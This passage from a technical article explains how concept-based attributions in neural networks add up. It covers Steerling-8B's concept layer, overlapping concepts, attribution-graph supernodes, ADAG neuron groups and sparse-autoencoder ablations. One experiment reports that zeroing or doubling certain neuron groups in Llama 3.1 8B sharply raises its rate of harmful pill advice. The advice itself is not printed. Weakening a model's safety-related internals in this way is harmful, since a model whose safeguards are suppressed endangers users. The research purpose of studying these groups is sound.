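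All these scores explain the output the network produces from the decoder's approximation, and that output may differ from the original. The printed figures imply that gradient-times-input scores from the nonlinear decoder missed the reconstructed output by at most 0.25 but the original output by roughly 5 to 8, so nearly all the error came from the reconstruction.

According to Kůr and colleagues, the main methods for discovering concepts have affine decoders, so the guarantee usually depends on the layers that follow. It holds for a class score computed by a final affine layer. It generally fails for concepts in earlier layers, and for probabilities, because the softmax function that produces them is nonlinear.

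### A language model with an additive concept layer

Developers can also build the affine structure into a model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Just before its last layer, the model has a vector h for each token (a word or piece of a word). A concept layer splits this vector into three parts:

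h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for 33,732 known concepts, which have human-readable labels. The second part, û, does the same for about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model found without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The last layer multiplies h by a vector W_y to get the logit of each candidate token y, which is the token's score before conversion to a probability. The logit therefore splits in the same way:

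ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A known concept with activation kᵢ and vector Kᵢ contributes kᵢKᵢ·W_y. We can add up the contributions of any set of concepts without error, because the last layer has no interactions between them.

This exactness does not depend on how well the model recognises concepts, because the residual ε would make up the difference even if all the activations were wrong. Zheng and colleagues add a similar leftover term to their coalition score. The size of the residual is therefore more informative. Madsen and colleagues added up the absolute values of the three terms in each logit and found that the residual accounted for 12.4% of the total on average. The other 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, so it overstates how much of the output a person can read.

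Without a residual, the concepts would account for 100% by construction, but removing it hurt the model's capabilities too much. The researchers therefore kept the residual but randomly dropped it during training so that the model would rely on it less.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and design, so this gap does not measure the effect of the concept layer alone. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the layer and concluded that the performance loss it causes does not grow with scale.

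An exact total does not determine how credit is split between concepts. If a known and an unknown concept carry the same information, the model can shift credit from one to the other without changing any logit. The training therefore penalises correlation between k̂ and û. This correlation rose sharply late in the main training run, and further training reduced the penalty from 1.91 to 1.55. The penalty does not apply to two known concepts that overlap, such as a broad topic and one of its subtopics. Their combined contribution is more reliable than either contribution alone, because shifting credit between them leaves the sum unchanged.

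### Totals for a passage

Readers usually want to explain a passage instead of a single token. Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a passage:

Γᵢ = Σ kᵢ,ₜ Kᵢ·W_yₜ

Here yₜ is the token the model produced at position t. The concept totals and the residual's total add up exactly to the sum of the produced tokens' logits. Setting a concept to zero lowers that sum by exactly Γᵢ if we keep the text and the other parts of h fixed, including ε, because recomputing ε would restore everything we removed.

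The sum of logits is not the same as the probability of the passage. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Over a passage of 100 tokens it contributes 200 but changes no probability, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A concept can also contribute +3 at one token and −3 at another, for a total of 0, even though it affected both.

The totals also don't predict what the model would write without the concept, since a different word early in the passage changes the context for all later words. They don't predict the effects of changes in earlier layers either. When the researchers added a concept's vector to earlier layers after the main training run, the concept layer often didn't respond. For roughly a third of less frequent concepts, the activation stayed near zero no matter how strongly they added the vector. The model responded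 more reliably after they trained it on such changes.

### Neurons and directions that belong to two concepts

In Steerling-8B, each concept has its own term in the sum, but when concepts are sets of neurons or pixels, the sets may overlap. Suppose three neurons score 3, 4 and 2, concept A contains the first two, and concept B contains the last two. The concepts' totals are 7 and 6, which add up to 13 instead of the neurons' total of 9 because the second neuron's 4 is counted twice.

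To avoid this, we can give each neuron a membership weight for each concept and multiply its score by each weight before adding. The concept totals are complete if every neuron's weights add up to 1, with an extra "other" category for neurons that belong to no concept. In the example, splitting the middle neuron equally gives totals of 5 and 4. Assigning it entirely to A gives 7 and 2, which also add up to 9, so completeness doesn't determine the weights.

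Double counting is harmless when measuring the effect of removing A or B alone. In an additive model, removing A lowers the output by 7, and removing B lowers it by 6. But it is wrong to present these numbers as shares of a whole, or to add them to predict the effect of removing both.

Directions can overlap in a less visible way. Suppose a layer's two values are (1, 0) and the output is the first value. Concept A is the direction (1, 0), and concept B is the direction (0.6, 0.8). A common way to measure a concept is to project the layer's values onto the concept's direction. The projection onto A contributes 1 to the output, and the projection onto B contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These contributions add up to 1.36, but the output is 1.

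The total is correct only if the concepts' vectors add up to the layer's activation vector. In this case, that vector is one unit of A and none of B, so the contributions are 1 and 0. Multidimensional Concept Discovery, a method described by Kůr and colleagues, meets this condition by dividing the layer into separate subspaces and treating the remainder as one more concept. Methods that only detect a concept along a direction have no decoder, so the completeness results don't apply to them.

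### Merged nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal units influenced an output and how strongly they influenced one another. These graphs can have thousands of nodes, so researchers merge related ones into "supernodes" with names like "Texas".

The rules for merging nodes usually leave some out. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group the features and tells it to leave weakly related ones ungrouped. It also keeps features that represent a word separate from those that promote or suppress it in the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) excludes any feature whose role or name is consistent in fewer than 60% of its test prompts. Scores for the named supernodes therefore don't add up to the total unless the analyst also reports a score for the ungrouped nodes.

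*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons automatically and then tests the groups by intervention. For each neuron, the method records which input words activated it and which output words it promoted, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It avoids combining neurons with opposite effects on the output, because their scores would cancel when added. With 16 groups, about 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

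ADAG describes a group by averaging its members' attributions. The average shows what a typical member does, but we have to multiply it by the number of members to get the group's total, and that number ranged from 13 to 51 neurons in one experiment.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting all neurons in a "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group related to capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most other groups made little difference when removed alone, which could mean they are unimportant or that other groups can replace them.

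A second experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful advice about pills. The model did so in 28% of 50 answers to the original prompt. The researchers correlated each group's attribution with the rate of harmful answers across many variants of the prompt. They then set each group's values to zero, or doubled them, in the original prompt.

| Group of neurons | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
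|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

If a group's attribution falls as harmful answers become more common, we would expect removing the group to increase them. Setting the first two groups to zero had the effect their correlations suggest, but setting the other three to zero had the opposite effect. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the "urgent medication reminders" group support following instructions in general. This is not a strict test of the attributions, because the correlations cover many prompts and the removals only one, but it does show that removing a group can have the opposite effect to the one its score suggests.

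### Comparing sums with joint removal

Sparse autoencoders, a popular source of internal concepts, describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features chosen from thousands. Researchers often test a set of these features by removing them together. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features lowered a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the nine selected features matter as a group, but it doesn't show whether their separate effects add up to the joint effect.

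In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) removed the 50 most important features of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, first one at a time and then all together. Each time, they measured the increase in the model's prediction loss, in nats. They also split each feature's contribution into the part along a single dominant direction, which accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the layer, and the remainder. They then repeated the test for each part.

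| What they removed | Sum of 50 separate increases | Increase from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole features | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Everything else | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The effects look almost perfectly additive in the first row only by coincidence. The other two rows show that separate removals greatly underestimate the importance of the dominant direction and overestimate that of the rest.

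Two invented features can reproduce the pattern. Suppose they contribute (5, 3) and (5, −3), where the first number is the component along the dominant direction, so together they give (10, 0). Suppose also that the model works well as long as the first number is at least 4 and the second is close to 0. Removing either feature leaves the first number at 5, which is enough, but moves the second too far from 0. Removing both keeps the second number at 0 but reduces the first to 0, which is too small. Separate and joint removal therefore cause damage for different reasons.

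Such cancellation was extreme in Qwen. For the features that jointly represent the dominant direction, the squared sizes of the other parts added up to 457 times the squared size of the parts' sum. For random sets of features, this ratio was about 1.

The features also depended on the autoencoder's random starting point. When Delisle and Tan retrained it from a different one, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match. They largely solved this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top features then recurred in the affected models.

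A feature can also lack a single match because another autoencoder splits it into several. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also tests replacements made of several features. A replacement passes if the effect of removing it differs from the effect of removing the original feature by at most half the original effect. The test measures the effect of removing the replacement's features together, so their separate effects don't have to add up.
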